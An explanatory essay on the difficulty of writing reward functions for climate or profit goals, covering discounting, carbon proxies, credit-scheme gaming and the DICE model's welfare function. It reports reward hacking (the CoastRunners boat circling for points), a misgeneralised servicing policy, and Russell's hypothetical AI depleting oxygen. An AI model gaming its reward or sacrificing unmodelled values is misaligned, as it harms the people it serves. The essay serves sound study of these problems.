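# Specifying reward functions for multi-party objectives such as climate or profit

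## What does it mean to give an AI system a goal such as less warming or more profit?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. The rule that produces this number is the reward function, and somebody has to write it, or build a program that learns it, before training can begin. This is fairly easy for a board game, because the players already agree on what counts as winning. It is much harder when the number has to represent a stable climate or a successful firm.

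Goals such as less warming or more profit are hard to specify for two reasons. First, a computer cannot directly observe the true objective, which is what the people concerned want, whether or not anyone can write it down. Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air or a firm's quarterly profit. Second, the people concerned are numerous and disagree. Each person or group with its own interests in what the system does is a party, and a firm has at least its owners, workers, customers and neighbours.

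### Rewards, returns and the discount factor

Suppose a program decides each morning whether to run a workshop's only machine or close for the day to service it. The program is the agent. The machine's condition, worn or sound, is the state, and running and servicing are the actions. Each evening the agent receives a reward, which here is the day's profit in hundreds of pounds. Running a worn machine earns 6 a day. Servicing earns 0 that day but leaves the machine sound, after which running it earns 10 a day. (A real machine would wear out again, but ignoring this keeps the sums short.) The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, and training means changing the policy.

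An agent that took account of today's reward alone would never service the machine. RL therefore ranks policies by their return, the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less. If Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, the discounted return is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

where γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, running the worn machine for ever gives 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60. Servicing it first gives 0 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 90, so servicing is the better choice. With γ = 0.5 the totals are 12 and 10, and the best policy is to run the worn machine for ever. The switch comes at γ = 0.6. Neither the machine nor the measure of profit has changed between the two cases. The discount factor also keeps the sum finite when a task has no end,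 which can make it look like a technical convenience, but it is part of the statement of the goal. Where the costs fall now and the benefits arrive decades later, as with much climate policy, it may matter as much as the choice of measure.

Standard training needs one number at each step because it works by comparison. A simple method keeps a running average of past rewards and makes an action more likely in future if it brings more than the average, and less likely if it brings less. Suppose the workshop reports two numbers each evening, profit and smoke, and running the machine hard raises both. The method then has no basis for making hard running more or less likely. Somebody has to decide how much profit offsets a unit of smoke, so that the two numbers can be combined into one. Combining several measures, or several parties' interests, into one number is called scalarisation.

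This practice rests on the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern RL, put forward in 2004. It holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves open whether this is true, since the answer depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) identifies two assumptions behind the hypothesis, that any two outcomes can be compared and that all their merits can be measured on a common scale. The goal of someone who thinks no sum of money makes up for the loss of an island does not fit these assumptions.

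### Silver and Sutton's case for measuring the world

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are typically trained in part with rewards based on human judgment. A rater picks the best of several answers, or an expert decides whether a proposed experiment is a good idea. David Silver and Richard Sutton call this "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), because people judge the action before anyone has seen its effects.

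Silver and Sutton argue that rewarding an agent according to a person's prejudgement of its plans puts a ceiling on its performance. If the rater cannot see that an odd-looking plan is good, the agent gets no reward for proposing it, and training steers it back towards plans the rater already understands. They propose grounded rewards instead, which come from measurements of the world. A person can still supply the measurement by reporting a consequence. Someone who eats a cake and says it was tasty gives a grounded reward, but an expert who only approves the recipe does not. For a science agent meant to reduce global warming, Silver and Sutton suggest a reward based on observed carbon dioxide levels. They also list profit, sales, stocks, income, economic indicators and climate metrics as usable signals. The chapter offers these as illustrations and gives no formula or experiment for any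 of them.

Silver and Sutton's evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by working against a proof checker. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, found strategies for chess and Go that changed how people play. Both results support the claim about the ceiling. But in both, the measurement is practically the same as the goal, because the checker accepts only valid proofs and the rules of the game determine who wins. The results show what an agent can gain from a grounded reward that nobody disputes, but not whether carbon dioxide or profit can serve as one. Silver and Sutton observe that earlier RL agents did not progress from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended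 problems whose rewards seem ill-defined. They expect agents with long streams of real-world experience and a wide choice of signals to do so.

They also foresee that an agent may pursue a reward signal blindly, and propose using the user's feedback to adjust the reward as problems appear, though this would not guarantee perfect alignment. The user in their examples is one person with one aim, such as getting fitter or learning Spanish. A climate goal has no such single user, and the parties to a firm would give conflicting feedback.

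Investors appear to take the general programme seriously. *Era of Experience* (2026), an article on a personal website, reports that Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a first funding round of about one billion dollars. The article presents the chapter as the idea behind the company.

### Reward, instruction and learned goal

To "give an AI system a goal" can mean several things, and arguments about profit-seeking or climate-saving AI often shift from one meaning to another. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning researchers use "goal" both for maximising return and for concrete accomplishments, such as grasping a spoon or getting to the refrigerator. With language models, a goal can also be a written request.

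Training uses a reward to adjust the system's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Once training is over, the system can usually run without the reward. The workshop agent would keep choosing between running and servicing even if the owner stopped recording profit.

An instruction is text that a finished model receives as input. When a manager types "maximise this quarter's profit" into a language model, the model's parameters ordinarily do not change, and there may be no program calculating profit. How the model responds depends on its earlier training, which may have rewarded something quite different, such as answers that raters liked. In Silver and Sutton's proposal, by contrast, the user's words select a reward, which then changes the agent. If the user says "improve my fitness", the reward function returns a number computed from heart rate, sleep and steps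 taken.

Observers have to infer a trained system's goal from its behaviour, and that goal can differ from the reward even when the reward was right. Suppose that every worn machine in the training workshop hummed and every machine in good condition was silent. A policy of servicing humming machines would then earn the same return as a policy of servicing worn ones, so training could produce either. In a new workshop where machines in good condition also hum, an agent with the humming policy would close the workshop for needless servicing day after day, and the owner would find no mistake in the reward function.

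*Paper 37* (2020), a set of notes on an OpenAI paper about a game-playing agent, reports that an RL agent's intentions are often difficult to infer from its behaviour, although some moves, such as striking a weakened enemy, have an obvious use.

These distinctions affect what an experiment can prove. If a language model told to make money cheats its customers, that is evidence about how it handles the instruction. It does not establish what training the model with profit as the reward would produce. Such training might make the cheating worse, remove it, or replace it with something nobody had thought to look for.

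### A boat race and a game of Dota

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of a badly chosen reward. Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which most people think the goal is to finish quickly and ahead of the others. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it circled repeatedly, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

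This is reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward as written without achieving what its designers intended. The fault lay in the reward, because the agent's behaviour fitted it closely and the agent had received no instruction that it could have misread.

DeepMind (2020) explained the case through shaping rewards, which an agent receives on the way to the final outcome and which make learning easier. These rewards can also change which policy is best, unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns each position a value and, leaving discounting aside, gives the agent the change in value when it moves. A boat that returns to its starting point therefore gains nothing overall from such rewards, whereas the targets in the lagoon rewarded it on every lap.

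Designers sometimes catch such faults by watching the agent. In *The Reward Problem*, Mathewson (2024) describes how Sony's researchers first rewarded a car-racing agent for its progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect the progress reward without risking a collision. The researchers then added a reward for overtaking.

OpenAI's Dota agent is an elaborate example of this kind of craftsmanship. Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each of whom controls a character called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other's base. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the aim was to maximise the probability of beating professional players. But a typical game lasts about 45 minutes and requires roughly 20,000 decisions, so the final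 result gives little indication of which decisions deserved credit. The researchers therefore rewarded 21 kinds of event. They set the weights at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and changed them only slightly afterwards. Some of the rewarded events were as follows.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy's main building from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
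| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |

When a reward function adds up several terms, each weight has to be judged alongside the others. The penalty of 0.6 for a kill looks like a mistake by itself, but a kill also brings gold and experience, which carry their own rewards, and the team used the penalty to keep the total from growing too large.

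Further rules adjusted the total. The team subtracted the average reward of the opposing side, so that one side's gain was always the other's loss. It scaled down every reward except the one for winning or losing as a game went on, because late play generates so many more events that training would otherwise have neglected the opening. It also needed a rule for sharing rewards among the five heroes. If ρᵢ is what hero i earned and ρ̄ is the team's average, hero i received

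rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ (tau), which the paper calls "team spirit", runs from 0, where each hero keeps its own earnings, to 1, where all five share equally. What the team ultimately cared about was τ = 1, the success of the whole side. Lower values early in training gave each hero a clearer signal about its own actions.

Berner and colleagues also ran a small-scale comparison in which the reward depended only on winning or losing. The agent learned far less efficiently but still became good enough to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently. For this run they lengthened the agent's horizon, the span over which future rewards keep much of their weight, from 180 seconds to an hour, because at a horizon of 180 seconds a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its full value. In the main design, intermediate rewards gave the agent feedback long before a win.

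With the hand-weighted reward, the agent, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions two games to none in April 2019. The design had no theoretical protection against the fault in the boat race. Berner and colleagues modelled it only loosely on potential-based rewards and state that the guarantees do not apply; for instance, a hero keeps its reward for gaining gold even after losing the gold. But the researchers had a practical safeguard. They could play the agent against people and see whether it won, so they would have noticed at once if a set of weights produced rich heroes and lost games. Even Go needed a convention for deciding the winner, as Mathewson points out, because players' rule sets differ in rare cases about how to score a finished game. The programmers had to adopt a convention that a computer could apply, and after that the winner was clear.

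An agent rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide or raising profit has no final result of this kind, which creates two problems. First, the measure may not track the true objective. Carbon dioxide can fall, or profit rise, in ways that leave people worse off, and an agent rewarded only on that number would be rewarded anyway. Second, the parties may not share an objective. The five heroes in Dota win or lose together, so the engineers could choose the sharing rule by asking what won games. But shareholders and workers have different interests when a firm cuts wages, as do a coastal city and a coal town when a government limits emissions. Mathewson adds that the people who design a reward may not be the people affected by the agent's behaviour. Better measurement can help with the first problem, but even with an exact record of how every person fared, somebody would still have to decide how much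 each person counts in the total.

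## How can atmospheric carbon fall while people are left worse off?

Silver and Sutton suggest the level of carbon dioxide as the reward for a climate agent, but hardly anyone cares about that level for its own sake. The air now holds between 420 and 430 parts per million (ppm), and people in crowded rooms often breathe air with twice that concentration without harm. Emissions add to the concentration, which matters because a higher concentration raises temperatures, and higher temperatures bring floods, heatwaves and failed harvests to particular places, leaving people there poorer, sicker or dead.

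A designer could base the reward on any quantity in this chain. The earlier quantities are easier to measure but further from the welfare of the people the agent is meant to help. Any quantity in the chain can improve without the next one improving.

### From emissions to welfare

Emissions can fall while the atmospheric concentration of carbon dioxide keeps rising, because the gas accumulates. In 2020, when the pandemic shut down much of the world economy, fossil-fuel emissions fell by about 5 per cent, yet the concentration still rose by more than 2 ppm. If an agent rewarded for lowering the concentration had achieved the same cut without harming anyone, its measure would still have worsened.

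The concentration also depends on how much carbon the land and sea take up. The ocean absorbs around a quarter of human emissions each year, according to the British marine laboratory PML (2026), but the amount varies. Diplomatic Courier cites research showing that the unusually warm ocean of 2023 absorbed about 10 per cent less carbon than expected. According to Gresham College's public lecture *What will it take to stop global warming*, climate scientists debated what concentration to aim for until the late 2000s. Much of the discussion since then has instead concerned the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can ever emit, because warming follows that total fairly closely.

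Carbon dioxide can fall without a matching fall in temperature, since other substances also warm or cool the planet. A country that replaces coal with natural gas emits less carbon dioxide per unit of electricity. But natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than the same mass of carbon dioxide, and if more than a few per cent leaks before it reaches the power station, the switch can increase warming for the first few decades.

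Lowering the concentration of atmospheric carbon does not undo all the damage done while it was high. Truthdig's *Oceans Would Perish Even If Levels of Atmospheric Carbon Were Reduced* describes a modelling study in which emissions continue unchecked until 2150 and people then remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. In the model, the deep ocean still stays acidic for many centuries, because currents have already carried the acidified water too deep for the removal to reach.

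Solar geoengineering would lower temperatures without removing carbon, by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the best-known proposal, aircraft would spray sulphur compounds into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines did something similar and cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. An agent rewarded on carbon dioxide would have no reason to use this method, but one rewarded on average temperature would have a strong reason to, and could reach its target while the ocean went on acidifying and some regions lost rain they depended on. The spraying would also have to continue, because the particles fall out of the air within a year or two. If it stopped suddenly, most of the warming it had masked would return within a decade or two.

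Solar geoengineering might still do more good than harm, since unmasked warming also hurts people and a modest amount of spraying might help most of them. But average temperature would be the same whether the spraying had helped most people or ruined the harvests of a few countries.

Other methods lower carbon dioxide but hurt people directly. An energy crop takes carbon from the air as it grows, and a power station that burns the crop and buries the resulting carbon dioxide keeps that carbon out of the air. But if the crop replaces food on good farmland, food prices rise. If they rise by 20 per cent, a family that spends half its income on food loses about 10 per cent of its purchasing power, while one that spends a tenth loses only about 2 per cent. Using straw and other farm waste instead largely avoids this conflict, but an agent rewarded on carbon alone would prefer them only if they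 were the easiest way to lower it.

Shrinking an economy also lowers emissions, and poor economies may be the least able to resist. The average American causes about 14 tonnes of fossil carbon dioxide emissions a year, and the average person in the poorest countries about 0.2 tonnes. A cut of 10 million tonnes a year would earn the same reward whether it came from taking all fossil energy away from some 50 million very poor people or from supplying 700,000 Americans with clean energy. Inverse mentions the extreme case, an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell in which eliminating humanity fixes climate change.

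### Russell's acid ocean

Russell gave a less obvious example in the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. He imagined a future United Nations climate summit, COP36, asking an AI system for help with ocean acidification. The delegates know that narrow objectives are dangerous, so they require that the by-products be non-toxic and that no fish be harmed. According to the BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI*, the system finds a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

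Losing a quarter of the oxygen is less deadly than it sounds. A breath at sea level would then contain about as much oxygen as a breath in Bogotá does today, though people who already live at high altitude would be in serious trouble. The example's point does not depend on the figure. In a passage that AI Impacts reproduces, Russell writes that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when the objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. Here the objective covers acidity, toxicity and fish but omits oxygen. If using more oxygen makes the reaction even slightly more effective, the highest-scoring plan uses as much as helps, because the score does not penalise using it. This happens often rather than always because changing a variable that has no bearing on the target does not improve the score. The danger is to things people value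 that the objective leaves out and the system can use up to improve its score.

The delegates could solve this problem by adding oxygen to their list, but Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that the list would still be incomplete. He sees very little chance of specifying human objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as a Go board. The thought experiment does not estimate how often a real list would miss something fatal, and it assumes that either no chemist inspects the plan in time or none can understand it.

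Research has found a milder version of the same trade-off in the ocean. Some proposals for removing carbon dioxide would fertilise the ocean with iron to grow more algae, which take up carbon and sometimes sink. Naked Capitalism's *Climate Engineering Would Alter the Oceans, Reshaping Marine Life* (2026), an article by researchers who assessed these methods, reports that a fraction of this carbon can stay in the ocean for hundreds of years, but much of it returns to the air as the algae decompose. Decomposition also uses up dissolved oxygen.

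The ocean has lost about 2 per cent of its oxygen in recent decades, mainly through warming. Carbon removal could slow this loss by limiting warming, but a study led by Andreas Oschlies of the GEOMAR research centre in Germany, and described by the University of Liège, found that some removal methods could make it worse. Diplomatic Courier names fertilisation, seaweed farming and artificial upwelling, which brings nutrient-rich deep water to the surface. Oceanographers noticed the problem because they modelled oxygen as well as carbon. An agent rewarded only for lowering carbon dioxide in the air would have had no reason to model oxygen.

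### Ten million tonnes against the weather

Even if lower carbon dioxide always made people better off, it would be a poor signal to learn from. Suppose an agent finds a way to avoid 10 million tonnes of emissions in a year, roughly the output of two or three large coal-fired power stations. To see what this does to the concentration, one needs the weight of 1 ppm. The atmosphere weighs about 5.14 × 10¹⁵ tonnes, and a molecule of carbon dioxide is 44/29 times as heavy as an average molecule of air, so

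1 ppm = 5.14 × 10¹⁵ × 10⁻⁶ × 44/29 ≈ 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The agent's 10 million tonnes therefore come to about 0.0013 ppm. The lasting effect would be smaller because emitted carbon dioxide divides between the air, the land and the sea, as a University of Oxford talk on ocean storage explains.

The concentration rises by about 2 ppm in some years and more than 3 ppm in others, largely because tropical plants take up less carbon during El Niño, a recurring warm phase of the Pacific. The ocean absorbs about a quarter of the roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted each year, and in 2023 its uptake fell short by about a tenth. Even that shortfall, 1 billion tonnes or 0.13 ppm, was a hundred times the agent's effect.

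If the yearly rise varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 ppm, and the agent avoids 10 million tonnes every year, its effect would equal two standard errors only after n years, where

n = (2 × 0.5 / 0.0013)² ≈ 600,000.

A learning method that compares each reward with a running average would make the agent less likely to repeat whatever it did in an El Niño year and more likely to repeat whatever it did the year after, whether those policies were good or bad.

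An agent could make its effect visible by acting on a larger scale. To change the concentration by 1 ppm within a year, it would have to add or remove 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about a fifth of the world's annual emissions. Trial and error on that scale would mean testing policies on everyone at once.

Silver and Sutton also imagine a science agent that builds and runs simulations. These would give it quick, clear feedback, but the reward would then depend on a climate model and any errors in it. A designer could instead use a chimney meter, which registers the agent's own effect within minutes, and reward the agent for each tonne of emissions it avoids. Carbon-credit schemes already pay firms in roughly this way, and they first have to settle how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of another gas should count as.

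### Methane on two scales

Governments usually convert other greenhouse gases into "carbon dioxide equivalent" using the global warming potential (GWP). GWP compares how much heat one tonne of a gas and one tonne of carbon dioxide trap over a chosen period. When the period is 100 years, the measure is called GWP100.

Methane traps heat strongly but lasts only about 12 years in the air, while much of the carbon dioxide we emit remains for centuries. A tonne of methane counts as about 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years (the GWP100 measure) and about 80 over 20 years. Suppose the same money can prevent the release of either 1 tonne of methane or 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An agent rewarded using GWP100 should cut the carbon dioxide, while one rewarded using the 20-year period should cut the methane. The choice of period sets the weight of near-term warming relative to later warming,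 much as a discount factor would.

GWP100 has another weakness. A herd of cattle of constant size releases new methane about as fast as its old methane breaks down, so after a few decades it holds temperature roughly steady instead of pushing it up year after year. Constant emissions of carbon dioxide do push it up. GWP100 treats the two alike. In 2018 climate scientists proposed GWP*, which depends mainly on the change in methane emissions. If E(t) is the methane emitted in year t, a later version of the formula gives

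E*(t) = 128 E(t) − 120 E(t − 20)

as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. Applied to three herds, with every figure in millions of tonnes a year, the two measures give very different results.

| Herd | Methane 20 years ago | Methane now | CO₂ equivalent by GWP100 | CO₂ equivalent by GWP* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and steady | 1.0 | 1.0 | 28 | 8 |
| Large, smaller by a tenth | 1.0 | 0.9 | 25.2 | −4.8 |
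| New and small | 0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 12.8 |

GWP* follows temperature more closely, so it is well suited to forecasting the warming from the world's total emissions. But if it is used to reward individual countries or farms, the owner of the shrinking herd appears to be removing carbon dioxide from the air while still emitting nine times as much methane as the newcomer. This would benefit a rich country with a long-established cattle industry and penalize a poor country building up its first dairy herds. Both measures are defensible summaries of the same emissions, but a designer who chooses between them is also choosing which parties can easily score well.

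### Paying factories to destroy waste gas

According to Carbon Brief's *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, a tonne of trifluoromethane (HFC-23) counts as 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, and a tonne of sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) as 16,300. HFC-23 is a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and factories can burn it cheaply. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, they could earn credits for doing so through the Clean Development Mechanism in developing countries and Joint Implementation in industrialised ones, including Russia. Each credit let its buyer emit one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

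Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016) puts the cost of destroying HFC-23 at less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at more than €24 in 2008. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 12,000 credits, so a factory could spend under €12,000 to destroy it and sell the credits for more than €288,000 at the peak price. The factory could easily profit from producing extra HFC-23 just to destroy it.

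In a study published in 2015 and reported in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss compared how much waste gas Russian plants produced before and after they could earn credits. HaloPolymer Perm produced 2 tonnes of waste SF6 for every 100 tonnes of useful SF6 before crediting, and 16.9 tonnes between 2008 and 2010. Waste HFC-23 also rose sharply, with no matching rise in useful products. Schneider estimates that the plants received between 28 and 33 million extra credits. Host countries could choose to supervise projects themselves, so only 3 per cent of all Joint Implementation credits came from projects under international supervision.

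The comparison is observational. In The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*, Kollmuss says that the researchers cannot prove fraud and can only point to the timing. The timing is still strong evidence. The newspaper reports that all three projects in the study began destroying more gas at the same time, in 2011, and an innocent explanation would have to account for that. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found an earlier parallel in the other scheme, where plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it.

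The meters may have been accurate. The plants did destroy the gas, just as the boat in OpenAI's racing game did hit its targets. But the scheme paid for destroying gas, so the plants produced more of it to destroy. The scheme needed to pay for the difference between actual emissions and the emissions that would have occurred without the payment. Nobody can measure what would have occurred, so regulators have to estimate it as a "baseline", and a firm that can raise its baseline can get paid more.

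Baselines can also be set too low. Carbon Pulse reports on a study by Resources for the Future, an American think-tank, of 12 HFC-23 projects in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013. Some factories received too many credits because they had increased production while regulators were setting their baselines. Others received too few because later rules held baselines below what the factories would otherwise have emitted. The two errors nearly cancelled, and the study concluded that on average these projects had little effect on net emissions. It warned that the result might not apply to other kinds of project, since factories found such strict terms worthwhile only because HFC-23 was very cheap to destroy. An agent seeking the highest reward would probably upset the balance between the errors, because it would choose over-credited projects if it could.

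Outside industrial gases, the record is mostly worse. Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate* reports that many Joint Implementation projects were already under way when their developers applied for credits, so the payment changed nothing. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combines studies of 2,346 projects with studies of similar measures that earned no credits, and covers about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. It estimates that less than 16 per cent of these credits represented real reductions. The share was highest for HFC-23, the gas with the worst reputation, at 68 per cent. It was 25 per cent for preventing deforestation, 16 per cent for destroying SF6 and 11 per cent for efficient cooking stoves. The study found no statistically significant reduction for wind power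 in China.

### Cuts that carbon targets did produce

Defenders of carbon targets can reply that these are failures of one kind of payment, and can point to good evidence that carbon pricing has often worked. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations on the effectiveness of carbon pricing* (Niklas Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2024) pooled 80 evaluations of 21 carbon taxes and trading schemes. At least 17 of the schemes reduced emissions, by 5 to 21 per cent compared with what they would have been otherwise. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results lowered the range to 4 to 15 per cent.

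Most of these schemes charge firms for what they emit, which removes the incentive that the Russian plants had. A factory that pays for every tonne of HFC-23 it releases gains nothing by making extra waste and burning it. A firm can still lower its bill by moving production to a country without a charge. But the regulator doesn't need to estimate what a firm would have emitted without the policy. Researchers still need that estimate to judge whether the policy worked, but it doesn't affect what any firm pays.

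Even the crediting schemes had some effect. Carbon Pulse describes a survey by Germany's NewClimate Institute of 1,310 Clean Development Mechanism projects. The survey suggests that the mechanism may have reduced emissions by a net 480 million tonnes in 2014, around 1 per cent of the world total. This was partly accidental, because credits had become so cheap that many projects carried on without claiming them, so no buyer could use them to emit more elsewhere.

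These studies measure tonnes of emissions, so they do not show that the people affected ended up better off. Many probably did, because the governments that set carbon prices had other aims. Several returned part of the revenue to households or exempted industries that might have closed. A government that met its carbon target by causing a recession would have had to answer to its voters. An agent rewarded only for lower carbon dioxide would have none of these other aims unless a designer wrote them into the reward.

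## What happens when a climate objective is written out in full?

Economists have been writing out climate objectives since about 1990, before anyone considered giving one to an RL agent. They use integrated assessment models, computer models that join the economy and the climate to compare policies. The most widely used is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which earned the economist William Nordhaus a Nobel prize. The US government has used it to put a price on the harm from each tonne of carbon dioxide. A policy's score in DICE depends on how much people can consume over the coming centuries, so carbon dioxide lowers the score only because warming reduces consumption.

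### The welfare function in DICE

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, give the objective of the 2023 version as

W = Σ L(t) × [c(t)^(1−φ) / (1−φ)] × Π(t)

with one term for every five years from 2020. W is a social welfare function, a rule that turns the well-being of all parties into one score for the group.

The average person's consumption in period t is c(t). In *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, an earlier draft of the same work, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) interpret consumption broadly to include leisure, health and environmental services as well as food and shelter. L(t) is the world's population, so a period with twice as many people counts for twice as much at the same standard of living.

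The fraction in square brackets converts consumption into utility, the model's measure of well-being. The parameter φ (phi) sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. The draft uses φ = 1.5, which makes an extra dollar worth 4^1.5 = 8 times as much to someone who consumes $10,000 a year as to someone who consumes $40,000. With φ above 1, the fraction is negative but still rises with consumption. Π(t) is the discount factor, which shrinks as t increases.

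W has the same form as an RL return. The reward at each step is population times utility, and the actions are how much to invest and what share of emissions to cut. DICE doesn't learn by trial and error, because its equations are simple enough for a program to calculate the best path directly. The most important equation is

net output = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × gross output

where Λ is the share of output that goes on cutting emissions and Ω is the share that warming destroys. In the draft, Ω = 0.003467 T², where T is warming in degrees Celsius since 1765. Three degrees of warming therefore costs 3.1 per cent of output. Eliminating all emissions in 2020 would have cost about 11 per cent of output, but eliminating half would have cost only about 1.8 per cent, because the cheapest cuts come first.

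With the published settings, the highest-scoring policy cuts emissions by 39 per cent in 2050 and 84 per cent in 2100. Warming reaches 2.6 degrees by 2100, compared with 3.6 degrees under current policies. Many people are surprised that the "optimal" policy misses the international target of 2 degrees. Barrage and Nordhaus now call it "cost–benefit optimal" to make clear that it relies on money values and standard economic assumptions.

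This objective covers everyone on Earth, but only through their average consumption. If a policy took $1,000 a year from each of a billion poor people and gave it to a billion rich people, c(t) and W would not change. The model does specify how to divide consumption between people alive now and people alive later, which economists have argued about for two decades.

### Stern, Nordhaus and the discount rate

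In a 2006 review of climate change for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern called for large, early cuts in emissions. His conclusion differed from Nordhaus's mainly because he used a lower discount rate, the yearly percentage by which future costs and benefits lose value. *Valuing the Future and Discounting in Random Environments* gives Stern's rate as 1.4 per cent and reports that Nordhaus has proposed 4 and even 6 per cent. In the 2024 paper the rate starts at 4.5 per cent and declines over time.

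Suppose that warming will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. The value of that damage today, at a constant annual discount rate r, is $1 trillion / (1 + r)^100. This is about $249 billion at 1.4 per cent and about $12 billion at 4.5 per cent. A government that used Stern's rate of 1.4 per cent would be willing to spend about twenty times as much to prevent the damage as one that used 4.5 per cent.

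The discount rate comes from a formula called the Ramsey rule,

r ≈ ρ + φg

where ρ (rho) is the rate at which well-being counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption per person. The second term is there because an extra dollar does less for people who are already richer.

| | Stern Review | DICE, 2023 draft |
|---|---|---|
| ρ, discount for coming later | 0.1% | 1% |
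| φ | 1 | 1.5 |
| g, growth in consumption per person | 1.3% | about 1.9% |
| r, resulting discount rate | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Value today of $1 in 100 years | 25 cents | 2 cents |

In both columns, expected growth lowers the value of a future dollar more than impatience does. If consumption grows at 1.9 per cent a year, people in a century will consume 6.6 times as much as people today, and with φ = 1.5 that growth alone makes an extra dollar worth one seventeenth as much to them. Discounting for impatience at 1 per cent a year then reduces the dollar's value to 37 per cent of that amount. The calculation assumes that the people who suffer the damage share in the growth. If warming leaves a farming region poorer than it is now, the growth term for that region should be negative, and a dollar there should count for more in the future than it does today.

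Stern argued for a low ρ on ethical grounds. *Optimal bioenergy power generation for climate change mitigation* quotes the review's position that a future generation "has the same claim on our ethical attention as the current one". He set ρ at 0.1 per cent rather than zero to allow for the chance that humanity dies out.

Nordhaus chose his parameters so that the model would match the returns people actually earn on investments. The argument for this is that money spent on preventing climate damage could be invested instead. If ordinary investments earn 4.5 per cent a year, $12 billion invested today grows to about $1 trillion in a century. Spending $100 billion today to prevent $1 trillion of damage then would leave future people with less than investing the $100 billion and giving them the proceeds.

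This is a good argument if somebody invests the money and the proceeds reach the people whose homes flood. No institution guarantees either. Market returns also reflect the choices of living people with savings, and future generations have no part in setting them. *Values in Time Discounting* uses the debate over the Stern Review to argue that the method of discounting mixes facts and values.

In the draft, Barrage and Nordhaus say that their approach is not an argument that existing incomes are fair, just as a marine biologist doesn't morally judge what whales eat. That is a reasonable defence of a model used only to describe markets. But when someone maximises W to choose a policy, or trains an agent on it, ρ determines how much future people count, wherever its value came from.

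The choice of discount rate has a large effect on the social cost of carbon, which is economists' measure of the harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. For 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus put it at $32 with a constant discount rate of 5 per cent, $87 at 3 per cent and $485 at 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, the benefits of limiting warming to 2 degrees outweigh the costs.

A lower rate also raised emissions in the early years, which a designer might not expect. Valuing the future more highly favours every long-term investment, including factories, so the best policy saved and invested more, and the larger economy emitted more.

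A designer who turns W into a reward function should base the discount factor on the whole rate r if the reward is in dollars, but only on ρ if it is in utility. The utility formula already makes a dollar count for less when people are richer, so applying a rate of 4.5 per cent from the economics literature to utility would count growth twice.

### Negishi weights

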